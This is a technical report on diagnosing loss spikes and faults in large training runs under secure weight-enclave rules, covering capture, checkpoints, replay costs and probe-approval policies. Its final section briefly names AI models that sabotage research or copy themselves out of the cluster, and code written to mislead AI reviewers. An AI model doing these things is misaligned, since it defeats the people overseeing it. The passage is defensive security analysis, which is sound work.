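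Some diagnoses need raw values, as with the overwritten gradient on the Huawei accelerators. A program could capture these values without revealing them to the host. At each step, it would copy selected tensors into a reserved part of accelerator memory, replacing the previous copy. If a statistic crossed its threshold, the accelerator would encrypt the copy and the host would store it.

With one sequence on each of 4,096 accelerators, the outputs of all 61 layers of K2-Horizon's largest model would take up about 6 gigabytes, or 4%, of each accelerator's memory. Copying them within the accelerator would take about 3 milliseconds at the memory speed assumed earlier.

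Storage is the tighter limit. The run had 376 spikes, including those on discarded branches. Saving the layer outputs for the whole batch once per spike would take 9.4 petabytes, while saving them for only the most unusual sequence would take 2.3 terabytes.

Parts of such a system exist. Beam's checkpoint software copies data from the GPUs while training continues and passes it to a separate process for storage. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says the same path can export activations, but doesn't report any use of this for debugging. The data also passes through ordinary host memory, so a secure version would need to encrypt it on the accelerator.

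The best measurements of capture overhead come from running trained models. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) describes a tool that collects internal tensors in GPU memory and transfers them in the background. The tool increased prompt-processing time by 1.4% and text-generation time by 5%, while ordinary PyTorch hooks more than doubled both. Training also has a backward pass and uses more memory, so capture overhead could be higher there.

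Engineers would also need somewhere to examine the captured tensors. Thiergart and colleagues place mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, inside the Weight Enclaves. The same systems could probably handle debugging data, and the enclaves' rules on approved code would apply to the analysis tools too.

A capture's usefulness also depends on what triggers it. A trigger based on the loss would have missed the runaway experts in *Step 3.5 Flash*. In slow failures, the cause can precede the visible change by thousands of steps, so a capture taken at the spike would show weights that were already damaged.

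## What can saved checkpoints and replay replace?

Even when a capture comes too late, a checkpoint from before the trouble may still exist. Engineers can inspect its saved values without running the model. They can also load it and rerun the steps that followed with more probes in the graph.

### What a checkpoint contains

A full checkpoint of the K2 Team's largest model takes up about 4.5 terabytes, including AdamW's averages. Keeping one every 250 steps would have filled about 8 petabytes by step 450,000. The team therefore deleted most older checkpoints over time, usually keeping one per 5,000 steps.

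An exact replay also needs the position in the data and the state of the random number generators. Weights & Biases' *How to handle training divergences with our new rewind feature* lists errors in both as causes of trouble after a restart. Training can continue from the weights alone, although this won't repeat the original run. For example, the K2 Team began phase 2 with only the weights from phase 1, discarding AdamW's averages, and raised the learning rate again over 1,000 steps.

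A checkpoint contains no activations or gradients. It also doesn't record what the chips were doing, such as which thread finished first or whether a bit flipped in a value that the program later overwrote. Engineers can recompute activations if they have the data, but they can't recover the state of the chips.

A checkpoint retains a little information about past gradients in AdamW's averages, $m$ and $v$. With the K2 Team's settings, a gradient loses half its influence on $m$ in about 7 steps and on $v$ in about 14, so the saved averages mostly reflect the last few dozen steps. Checkpoints can also miss short-lived changes. In the example from Bai and colleagues, $v$ kept shrinking for 63 steps after the curvature had passed its threshold. If checkpoints had been saved every 250 steps, there would have been about a one-in-four chance that one was saved during those 63 steps.

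### Examining weights and optimizer state at rest

*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (Wadell, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) used weight matrices to diagnose a failure in MIST, a family of chemistry models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The loss jumped and never came back down, although the program kept running.

The team calculated $\lambda_{\max}$, the largest eigenvalue, for the weight matrices in the attention and feed-forward layers, as a measure of how strongly each matrix can stretch its input. Immediately after the jump, the values for the feed-forward matrices became nearly equal, while those for the query, key and value matrices stayed as spread out as before. The typical size of $\lambda_{\max}$ hardly changed in either group, so an average would not have shown the difference.

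This pointed to the feed-forward layers but didn't explain the failure. The team tested other explanations with new training runs. Switching to fp32 made no difference, and the jumps recurred on three types of GPU, with different tokenizers and different data orders. More weight decay only delayed them, and models with fewer than 10 layers didn't have them. A lower $\beta_2$ and an architecture that normalizes values before each block stopped the jumps.

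Wadell and colleagues used 40 GPUs for their production run, so they could do many comparison runs. A team training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would have to do most of these tests on smaller models, which may not fail in the same way.

A checkpoint also stores Adam's running averages of each weight's gradient, $m$, and squared gradient, $v$. Molybog, Albert and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning*, studied the ratio $u = m/(\sqrt{v}+\epsilon)$, which Adam multiplies by the learning rate. If a weight's gradients are independent noise around zero, they mostly cancel in $m$, and with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ a typical $u$ is about 0.23 in size. If the gradient keeps the same size and sign, $u$ is close to 1 or −1. The team found that in healthy training, a histogram of $u$ over a layer's weights was bell-shaped. Gradients that persist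 from step to step would push it toward two peaks, and the team argues that Adam can then make large updates almost unrelated to the downhill direction. Engineers can draw this histogram from a checkpoint without running the model.

Such methods need no training data. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes WeightWatcher, a public tool that calculates spectral statistics directly from weights. But a statistic averaged over the whole model can hide differences between types of matrices. *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (2026) found that query, key, output and feed-forward matrices develop differently even within one layer.

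It is harder to tell which values are abnormal. *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training* (2025) compared stable and unstable runs and concluded that an engineer would need a stable run for comparison to recognize a coming failure from the largest singular value of the weights. In one unstable run, the stable rank stayed near 400 until just before the failure, when it dropped sharply. Checkpoints saved every few hundred steps could easily miss that drop.

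Comparing two checkpoints reveals more than looking at one. Huang and colleagues examined weight changes over 500 steps and got a clearer signal when they converted the changes in the query and key matrices into their combined effect on attention scores. In a milder version of their experiment, this signal appeared before the loss turned upward at step 36,000. The K2 Team could make the same comparison with its recent checkpoints, but the ones it kept long-term are too far apart.

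Outside researchers can sometimes get the comparison run as well. LLM360 had two major loss spikes while training one of its earlier models, K2 (unrelated to Kimi K2). For every checkpoint it released from a spike, it also released the matching one from normal training, according to the model card *K2 Spike 2*. The first spike lasted about 34 checkpoints, so researchers can follow the damage as it develops.

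### The spike that kept coming back

The spike near step 199,555 of the 375-billion-parameter run is the best-documented recent case of replay. After the loss jumped, the run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500. *K2-Horizon* gives this account of what followed:

| Resumed from | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| step 199,500 | 10 | six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked between steps 199,538 and 199,542 |
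| step 196,000 | 1 | passed without a spike |
| step 199,500, later | 4 | passed without a spike |
| step 200,500 | more than 40 | did not get past a spike near step 200,520 |
| step 200,000 | a further rollback | got past it |

There were also spikes near steps 199,860 and 199,900. The rollback to step 196,000 got the run past one spike, but the model was still prone to others.

The pattern suggests that the model's state mattered a great deal. Five of the six attempts before the deeper rollback spiked, but none of the five after it did, probably because the four later resumes used a new checkpoint that the replay had written at step 199,500. If the five spikes had fallen at random among these 11 attempts, all would have landed in the first six only 1.3% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, since the five clean attempts share a history.

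The problem was probably in the weights rather than in AdamW's averages. Forty steps after a resume, only about 13% of the checkpoint's $v$ and less than 2% of its $m$ remain. The rest comes from newer gradients. But the old averages could still have pushed the weights in a bad direction during the first few steps.

Chance also affected when the run spiked and whether it spiked at all. The original spike came near step 199,555, the replays spiked 13 to 17 steps earlier, and one attempt didn't spike there at all. Exact repetitions would have failed at the same step every time, so something differed between attempts, most likely rounding. Near step 200,520, however, chance alone was not enough to get past the spike. Forty attempts in a row failed, which would have a probability of only 1.5% if each had a 10% chance of success.

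It is less clear what role the data played. A resumed run normally trains on the same batches as the original. If this one did, the replay from step 196,000 trained on the batches that had preceded the spike and did not spike, so those batches could not have caused it alone. They may still have triggered it in a model that was already close to instability.

Bitwise determinism, which helps engineers find faulty chips, could have made the rollback useless. With identical batches and arithmetic, a replay from step 196,000 would have reached the same weights at step 199,500 and spiked again. To avoid the spike, the team would also have had to change something, such as the data order or the learning rate. An exact recurrence would be ideal for diagnosis, however.

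### The same batches with different weights

An older experiment separates the effects of data and model state more clearly. Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from 2022, had roughly 20 loss spikes, according to *COPUS* (2026). Molybog and colleagues report that the PaLM team restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches, and the spike did not recur. The team later fed the skipped batches to the model again, and those batches caused no spike.

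If the batches alone had been at fault, they should have caused spikes the second time too. The result suggests a spike needs a particular combination of batch and model state. *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models* (2026) similarly found that runs differing only in their random starting weights can spike at different steps.

Data can still make spikes more likely. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) found many long, repetitive sequences in batches where spikes occurred, though such sequences also appeared in batches without a spike. A sequence that caused a spike in a large model might not cause one in a smaller model trained on the same data, or in the same model after the data was reshuffled. Excluding these sequences from the loss made spikes rarer but did not eliminate them.

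Some teams have a routine for handling loss spikes. *Every FLOP Counts* describes a system that skips the update when the loss spikes and randomly mixes the same data back into later batches. If the spike persists, the system lowers the learning rate.

An engineer who saves only the bad batch may be unable to reproduce the failure, because replay also needs the weights from shortly before the spike.

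### Adding probes after the fact

*Multiversion Hindsight Logging for Continuous Training* (Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2023) presents FlorDB, a general replay tool. An engineer starts with minimal logging, such as the loss, and adds more log statements only after something goes wrong. FlorDB retrieves the old run's code version and settings, inserts the new statements, and reruns only the necessary parts from checkpoints. It estimates how long the replay will take to within 5%.

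In the paper's example, an engineer learns that a vision model for cars has begun to miss pedestrians. Nobody had logged a separate score for pedestrians, so the engineer adds one and applies it to past versions. The score had fallen from about 0.52 in June to 0.24 in late August. This score depends only on the finished model, so FlorDB loads each saved version and skips the training loop. Measuring a gradient norm at every step would require repeating the training.

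A team can replay intervals in parallel because each starts from its own checkpoint. With enough chips, it could replay all 14 of the 250-step intervals between steps 196,000 and 199,500 at once, then look for the first unusual layer. Rounding differences would also accumulate over fewer steps than in one long replay.

This method would have suited the K2 Team's spike well, because the spike recurred in five of six attempts, starting about 40 steps after the checkpoint. A replay could have returned the largest activation, expert output, query and key in every layer, and saved complete tensors for only the last few steps. The spike recurred despite small differences between attempts, so extra probes would probably not have prevented it.

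Replay also gives access to the model at the peak of a spike, which regular checkpoints usually miss. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues examined a 162-million-parameter model at one such peak and ranked its predictions on held-out text by loss. The worst prediction came after "The Command", where the correct next token was "ery", as in "Commandery". The model gave the token "ible" a logit of 782, and the loss was 610. When the team replaced "Command" with a comma, the largest logit fell to 95 and the loss to 12.7. This test needed only one sequence and a copy of the weights, but while it shows how the model failed, it doesn't explain why.

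A checkpoint also lets a team compare several remedies from the same starting point. Marin did this after spikes began around step 70,000 in its 32-billion-parameter model, according to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). It tried rebuilding the optimizer's averages and using other optimizers from step 80,000 to about step 82,000, but these tests failed. The successful version started from the same step, used QK Norm and kept the optimizer's averages.

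If a rare chip fault or race condition doesn't recur during replay, engineers still need fingerprints from the original run. A callback also helps only if it was already in place when the event occurred.

### What a replay costs

With a checkpoint every 250 steps, reaching a given event takes a replay of up to 250 steps, or 8.4 billion tokens in the K2 Team's run. Training takes about six operations per token for each active parameter, and this model uses about 24 billion of its parameters for each token. The whole interval therefore takes about $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ operations. The table assumes that each GPU performs 400 trillion per second:

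| What the engineer repeats | Tokens | GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| forward pass on one sequence | 8,192 | about 1 second |
| one training step | 34 million | 3.3 hours |
| steps 199,500 to 199,538 | 1.3 billion | 125 hours |
| a full 250-step interval | 8.4 billion | 825 hours |
| 5,000 steps between long-term checkpoints | 168 billion | 16,500 hours |

Replaying the 250-step interval on 4,096 GPUs would take about 12 minutes, plus the time to restart. That is 0.06% of the run's steps, which is little extra compute for diagnosing a failure that has already stopped training. If spikes fall evenly between checkpoints, each replay would take 125 steps on average. Replaying all 376 spikes once would then add about 10% to the run, so engineers would have to choose the few that matter.

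Slow failures take more compute to replay because the nearest useful checkpoint may be far back. One rollback in the K2 Team's 7-billion-parameter run went back 22,124 steps. In a run with long-term checkpoints 5,000 steps apart, engineers would first need to find which interval to replay. Weight statistics from the saved checkpoints could help them find it without replay.

A replay can sometimes use fewer chips than the original run. The weights, optimizer averages and gradients of the 375-billion-parameter model take up about 6 terabytes in fp32, so 64 GPUs with 141 gigabytes each could hold them, with some room left for activations. These GPUs would process each batch in many small pieces and take about 13 hours to run 250 steps.

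The smaller setup may not reproduce the failure, though. In *Mellum2 Technical Report*, halving the number of machines shifted a secondary loss because each parallel group then processed more pieces of the batch per step. A spike that depends on how the batch is split or the order in which numbers are added may move or disappear.

Training a smaller model instead is even riskier, because the instability may not appear at that size. Of the four models Molybog and colleagues trained, the 546-billion-parameter model had prominent spikes and the 65-billion-parameter model had moderate instabilities, but the 7- and 30-billion-parameter models never diverged explosively.

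Engineers can answer many questions with far less than a full replay. They can compute weight statistics one matrix at a time. Inspecting the activations for a suspicious sequence takes only a forward pass, and the bf16 weights fit on one host with eight GPUs. Eight documents and a frozen model were enough to expose the rounding error in FlashAttention's gradients. A small part of the computation is enough when the fault is already present in the saved weights or in a single calculation. If the fault builds up over many updates, engineers have to replay those updates at full batch size.

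### Keeping the analysis inside the enclave

Saved checkpoints and replay both work without host callbacks in the live run, but the weights still need protection. Examining a checkpoint requires decrypting it, and an ordinary analysis script would then have every weight in plaintext, at full fp32 precision. Running that script on a training host would expose more than most callbacks do.

The analysis therefore has to stay in a Weight Enclave. It could run on accelerators as a signed program, or on a few separate machines that the team trusts with plaintext. The separate machines would allow familiar tools and be easier to guard than thousands of hosts. But they would become an obvious target, since they hold both complete checkpoints and the keys to decrypt them.

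Thiergart and colleagues require all enclave software to be tested and signed, including public tools such as WeightWatcher, an engineer's new scripts, and replays with new probes. Testing and signing standard analysis tools and replay programs before the run would avoid most of the delay during a failure.

The results can be small enough to leave the enclave. Calculating $\lambda_{\max}$ for the three weight matrices of every routed expert in the K2 Team's largest model would produce 33,408 numbers, or about 134 kilobytes. Sending them out at the 24 kilobytes per second assumed earlier would take about 6 seconds, while sending a full checkpoint would take 6 years. Reviewers would have to read the code first, as with in-graph summaries.

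Checkpoints are also harder to move than on an ordinary cluster. The K2 Team copied completed checkpoints to Amazon's cloud storage, which a cluster without outside connections can't do. If the analysis machines are in a different enclave, the draft's *security architecture* requires transfers above the bandwidth limit to go on encrypted physical media.

The draft raises doubts about defenses against composition attacks in training, and its open questions extend those doubts to mechanistic interpretability. Debugging a checkpoint is similar to interpretability work because engineers often choose the next calculation only after seeing the last result.

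## What would slower debugging cost, and which rules short of a ban would reduce it?

Debugging usually takes several rounds of adding a probe, reading the result and deciding what to measure next. On an ordinary cluster, each round takes little more than a restart. In a Weight Enclave, the team must also test and sign the new code every time.

### A simple cost model

Over one training run, these delays cost roughly

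$$\text{cost} = N \times (k \times d) \times (s \times G \times p)$$

- $N$ is the number of incidents that the existing probes cannot explain.
- $k$ is the number of new probes per incident.
- $d$ is the number of hours that approval adds to each probe.
- $s$ is the share of the cluster's work that goes to waste during the wait.
- $G$ is the number of accelerators, and $p$ is the price of using one for an hour.

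The value of $s$ is 1 if every chip sits idle, or if the chips keep training but the team later discards that work. It is close to 0 if the run continues normally while engineers investigate.

The model covers all new code in the enclave, including in-graph summaries, so a secure cluster would incur most of this cost even if it allowed callbacks. A ban adds to the cost only when engineers can't diagnose the problem with summaries, captured tensors and replay.

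### How long real diagnoses take

At ByteDance, diagnosis times range from seconds to days. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* reports that the average time from locating a fault to a successful restart was 93 seconds for errors from CUDA (NVIDIA's GPU programming platform) and 71 minutes for NaNs. The slowest NaN case took two hours. Engineers needed over an hour and a half to diagnose one hang by hand, and more than eight hours of offline stress testing to find a GPU with silent data corruption.

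The longest diagnosis in the paper delayed the run very little. A job hung during an evaluation, and the monitoring software compared which functions each process was running. Six machines stood out, so the system replaced them and restarted the job. Background tests then took several days to show that two of the six had defective cores. ByteDance deliberately removes a whole group of suspect machines quickly and looks for the exact cause later.

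Some faults go unnoticed for much longer than any review would take. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) mentions a subtle bug in tensor parallelism, a method in which each GPU holds a slice of every weight matrix. According to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), all the GPUs used the same random seed when each should have had its own. The team noticed only after a trillion tokens, when the 3-billion-parameter model did worse than expected, and had to restart the whole run. Comparing fingerprints of each GPU's starting weights might have exposed the bug at step 0, because slices with the same seed and shape would probably have been identical.

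*No Second Run* (2026) describes how a new team trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 11.8 trillion tokens in three months. With help from AI agents, the team resolved five problems involving data, software and training settings in about a month. The team estimates that such diagnoses can take months without agents and shared records, but it made no comparison.

Published accounts rarely count the probes engineers added during a diagnosis, but they do show how often large runs change their code. ByteDance made 20 manual code or data changes in a three-month run and 31 in a one-month run, at an average of 57 seconds each. Non-urgent changes wait up to 24 hours for the next failure. The training software in *No Second Run* went through more than 130 versions, or about ten a week. A secure team would need a way to approve ordinary updates at that rate anyway, so a few extra probes would add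 little work.

No one seems to have published a measurement of how long review and signing take on a high-security training cluster. Thiergart and colleagues give no figure either, so any value for $d$ is a guess.

### A worked example

Suppose a cluster of 10,000 GPUs trains one model for 90 days at $3 per GPU-hour. Each hour costs $30,000, and the whole run costs $64.8 million.

| Input | Low | High | Basis |
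|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained incidents ($N$) | 2 | 5 | ByteDance's replay rate; the five diagnoses in *No Second Run* |
| New probes per incident ($k$) | 1 | 3 | guess |
| Added delay per probe ($d$) | 4 hours | 48 hours | guess |
| Share of work wasted ($s$) | 5% | 100% | run continues; run stops |
| **Total cost** | **$12,000** | **$21.6 million** | |

The low figure for incidents comes from 19 ByteDance jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs each, in which only 1.23% of failures needed a replay to find the faulty machine. The three-month run had 155 incidents, not counting planned changes, so the same rate would give about two replays. Some anomalies also need no diagnosis. *Mellum2 Technical Report* reports that the regular dips in the model's loss were small and had no measurable effect on training.

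In the low case, the delays cost 0.02% of the run. In the high case, they cost a third of it, because the cluster spends 30 of its 90 days waiting. To see which input matters most, take the high case and set one input at a time to its low value:

| Input set to its low value | Cost |
|---|---|
| none | $21.6 million |
| incidents | $8.6 million |
| probes per incident | $7.2 million |
| delay per probe | $1.8 million |
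| share of work wasted | $1.1 million |

The share of work wasted affects the totals most, followed by the delay per probe. The price of a GPU changes the totals but not their size relative to the cost of the run.

The deepest rollback reported for the largest *K2-Horizon* model discarded 4,217 steps, or about 141 billion tokens, which is 0.9% of the run. On the hypothetical cluster, repeating that share of the run would take about 20 hours and cost about $610,000. A single 48-hour wait with every chip idle would cost more than twice as much, and the high case would cost as much as 36 such rollbacks.

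The high case is probably too pessimistic for a team that plans ahead. Interruptions took up about 3% of ByteDance's three-month run, partly because the team didn't wait for a full explanation before restarting. The K2 Team also rolled back 40 times, 35 of them after a spike, and went on training. But continuing is risky when nobody knows the cause, because with a bug like the shared random seed, every step trained while waiting for an explanation is also wasted.

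### Faults that appear only at scale

A team could avoid much of the delay by debugging small, unprotected models outside the enclave. This works only if the fault also occurs there.

Small models can reproduce some instabilities. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* cites a 2023 study that reproduced growing attention scores and diverging output logits at small scale. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues could choose which type of instability a 1.4-billion-parameter model would have by adjusting its learning rate. But an engineer has to know which instability to reproduce. Marin built its 32-billion-parameter model largely by scaling up a recipe that had behaved well at 8 billion, and the larger model still developed the loss spikes described earlier, so repeating the 8-billion-parameter run would probably have revealed nothing.

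Other faults depend on the number of machines. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by the infrastructure company Lablup, covers a cluster of 504 GPUs in 63 machines. Tests on two to four machines went well, but on 60 machines, training took more than eight hours to start instead of a few minutes. Each machine's storage traffic looked normal, but together the machines sent so many small, scattered reads that they overloaded the service that keeps track of files.

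Five organizations ran the cluster. The diagnosis was hard, but they found the cause without using any values from the model, by putting measurements from the application, scheduler, network and storage on one timeline. Splitting the data files by process and changing the storage settings cut the startup time to under eight minutes.

The way a program divides its work can also create bugs. The shared-seed bug can occur only on two or more GPUs. In *No Second Run*, the data loader changed the order of the training examples when a job resumed with a different number of data-parallel groups (sets of GPUs that each process a different part of the batch). That bug would also spoil a replay on fewer GPUs, because the replay would train on different batches from the original run. Rare hardware faults are hard to find on a small cluster because it has fewer chips.

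Many of these faults depend on the size of the cluster, not on what the model has learned. Before the real run, a team could therefore rehearse with the full-size program and random weights, and allow any callback during the rehearsal. There would be no valuable weights to steal, although the training code would still need protection. Ten hours of rehearsal on the example cluster would cost $300,000, about half as much as the rollback above. Afterward the team would have to wipe the hosts, since unreviewed code could leave something behind. A rehearsal would still miss problems that develop late in training, such as Marin's.

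### Rules between free use and a ban

| Rule | What an attacker on a host could get | What the rule saves | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed library of fixed probes | the approved statistics | the wait for any probe already in the library | questions nobody anticipated |
| Prints limited to scalars | one number per print | most of the review, since software can check the size | diagnoses that need whole tensors |
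| Callbacks only on trusted hosts in the enclave | whole tensors, on a few machines | nearly all restrictions during a replay | faults that appear only in the full run |
| Free debugging on small models outside | training code and small models | the entire wait | faults that appear only at scale |
| Emergency exception approved by two people | whatever the emergency code sends | most of the wait | hurried decisions and staged emergencies |

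A signed library lowers the number of incidents that existing probes can't explain. It can include the norms, maxima, flags and fingerprints described earlier, along with tools that measure time. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes one that collects data on communication between GPUs every 5 to 20 seconds. If the job hangs, the tool works out which GPUs are waiting for which others and traces the delay to its source. The team tested it with about 1,500 failures it caused deliberately. The tool uses less than 1 megabyte of host memory per GPU and doesn't slow training.

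*ARGUS* (2026) argues for permanent tracing and diagnosis within minutes on clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs. Ordinary monitoring can show that a run has slowed down, but not whether the cause is a slow GPU program, blocked communication or a pause in Python. Lablup's cluster had no such tracing and didn't record the speed of each training step, so operators recognized slow machines only by comparing whole sessions.

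The library can also contain complete test procedures. ByteDance's replay test, for example, looks for a faulty machine among 24 by dividing them into six groups of four and running a shortened version of the model on each group. It then regroups the machines and repeats the test. If the fault appears in the group with machines 12, 13, 14 and 15, and then in the group with 1, 7, 13 and 19, machine 13 is faulty because it is the only one in both groups. The test keeps the original way of splitting the model across GPUs, so it preserves some of the conditions that a small model would lose. Engineers only need to know which groups failed.

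Most of the library's output would have to stay inside the enclave. Lablup's cluster, which had only 504 GPUs, collected 751 kinds of measurement, totaling 126 gigabytes over 55 days before compression. That is about 27 kilobytes per second, slightly more than the outbound limit of 24 kilobytes per second assumed earlier.

Limiting prints to scalars is easy to enforce, because the compiled graph lists the size of every array that a callback receives. But the rule must also limit the number of prints, because a print inside a loop could send out a whole weight matrix one number at a time. Even with both limits, a few scalars could reveal an encryption key, so reviewers would still have to check what each number is.

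Trusted hosts would give engineers the most freedom. The 64-GPU replay described earlier would need only eight hosts, compared with 512 for a cluster of 4,096 GPUs. The team could guard those eight closely, allow callbacks on them and disconnect them from everything else while they hold plaintext. This would still break the draft's rule that accelerators must keep sensitive memory hidden from the host, so it would need a formal exception. It would also need a faster way to approve code, or engineers would still wait for approval of each new callback.

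Small models outside the enclave pose the least risk to the protected weights. They still carry some risk, because an attacker who learned the training methods might not need the weights. Thiergart and colleagues also count research and software among the assets to protect. The SL5 network has no outside connections, which limits this risk.

An emergency exception that let two people approve a probe in one hour instead of 48 would cut the high-case cost from $21.6 million to $450,000. The draft already requires two people, one of them with the highest clearance, to authorize sensitive operations on protected weights. But it doesn't offer such approval as a substitute for testing and signing code.

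This rule is weak because an attacker may be able to cause the emergency. Someone who can corrupt a few gradients can make the run fail, then wait for tired engineers to approve code they haven't read properly. The exception would be safer if it applied only to a replay on isolated machines, expired after a few hours and never allowed raw values to leave the enclave. Meanwhile, the live run could continue from an earlier checkpoint, which would reduce the wasted work.

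### AI systems that debug training runs

The agents in *No Second Run* mostly searched existing records. They had access to each layer's loss, each module's gradient norms, each expert's load, code changes, 106 training settings and the results of earlier investigations.

In one test run, the agents noticed that layers 15 and 18 were using their experts very unevenly. MaxVio, which measures how far the busiest expert's load exceeds the average, rose above 14 in layer 15, so one expert received more than 15 times the average number of tokens. MaxVio averaged over all layers looked normal. The agents compared the curves with the history of the code and settings, and traced the problem to a change in the penalty that balances the experts and its interaction with the optimizer.

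The team then changed the penalty, the learning rate and the router's optimizer. At the same point in the main run, layer 15's MaxVio was about 5, although it rose again later. Because these settings changed together, it's unclear which change helped. The diagnosis needed only statistics that a signed program could return. An agent that uses such records better should reduce the number of new probes.

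Agents also traced strange model outputs back to the training data. One test model answered a request for a dinner recommendation by inventing a multiple-choice question. The agents wrote detectors for such patterns, searched 1,053 subsets of the data and followed suspect data through more than 30 processing stages. They traced the dinner response to poorly filtered synthetic questions in a public dataset. Humans decided which cases to investigate first and approved every fix.

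Agents can also write new probes far faster than people can review them. Suppose reviewers can handle an average of five probes a day. If requests arrive at random and review times vary in the usual way for a simple queue, the average time from request to approval is

$$\frac{1}{5 - \lambda}\ \text{days}$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of requests per day. With 2.5 requests a day, approval takes about 10 hours. With 4.5, it takes two days, the delay in the high case above. With more than five, the queue keeps growing. An agent that tests twenty ideas at once could therefore slow down the one probe that matters.

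Reviewers also have more reason to be suspicious of code written by an AI agent. Thiergart and colleagues count AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the cluster as threats, though this version of their draft has no specific defenses against them. If the agent runs on the model that the enclave protects, the code it writes could help that model copy itself out. An AI reviewer would save time, but the draft warns that attackers may write code to mislead AI reviewers.

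A team could avoid most of this by letting agents request probes without writing them:

```python
request_probe(tensor="layers.40.output", statistic="max_abs", every=10)
```

Reviewers would approve the function once, with a fixed list of tensors and statistics and a limit on the total output. If the signed program takes the choice of tensor and statistic as an input, a new request needs no new code. An agent could then make hundreds of requests without adding to the review queue, and humans would review only the probes that the list doesn't cover.
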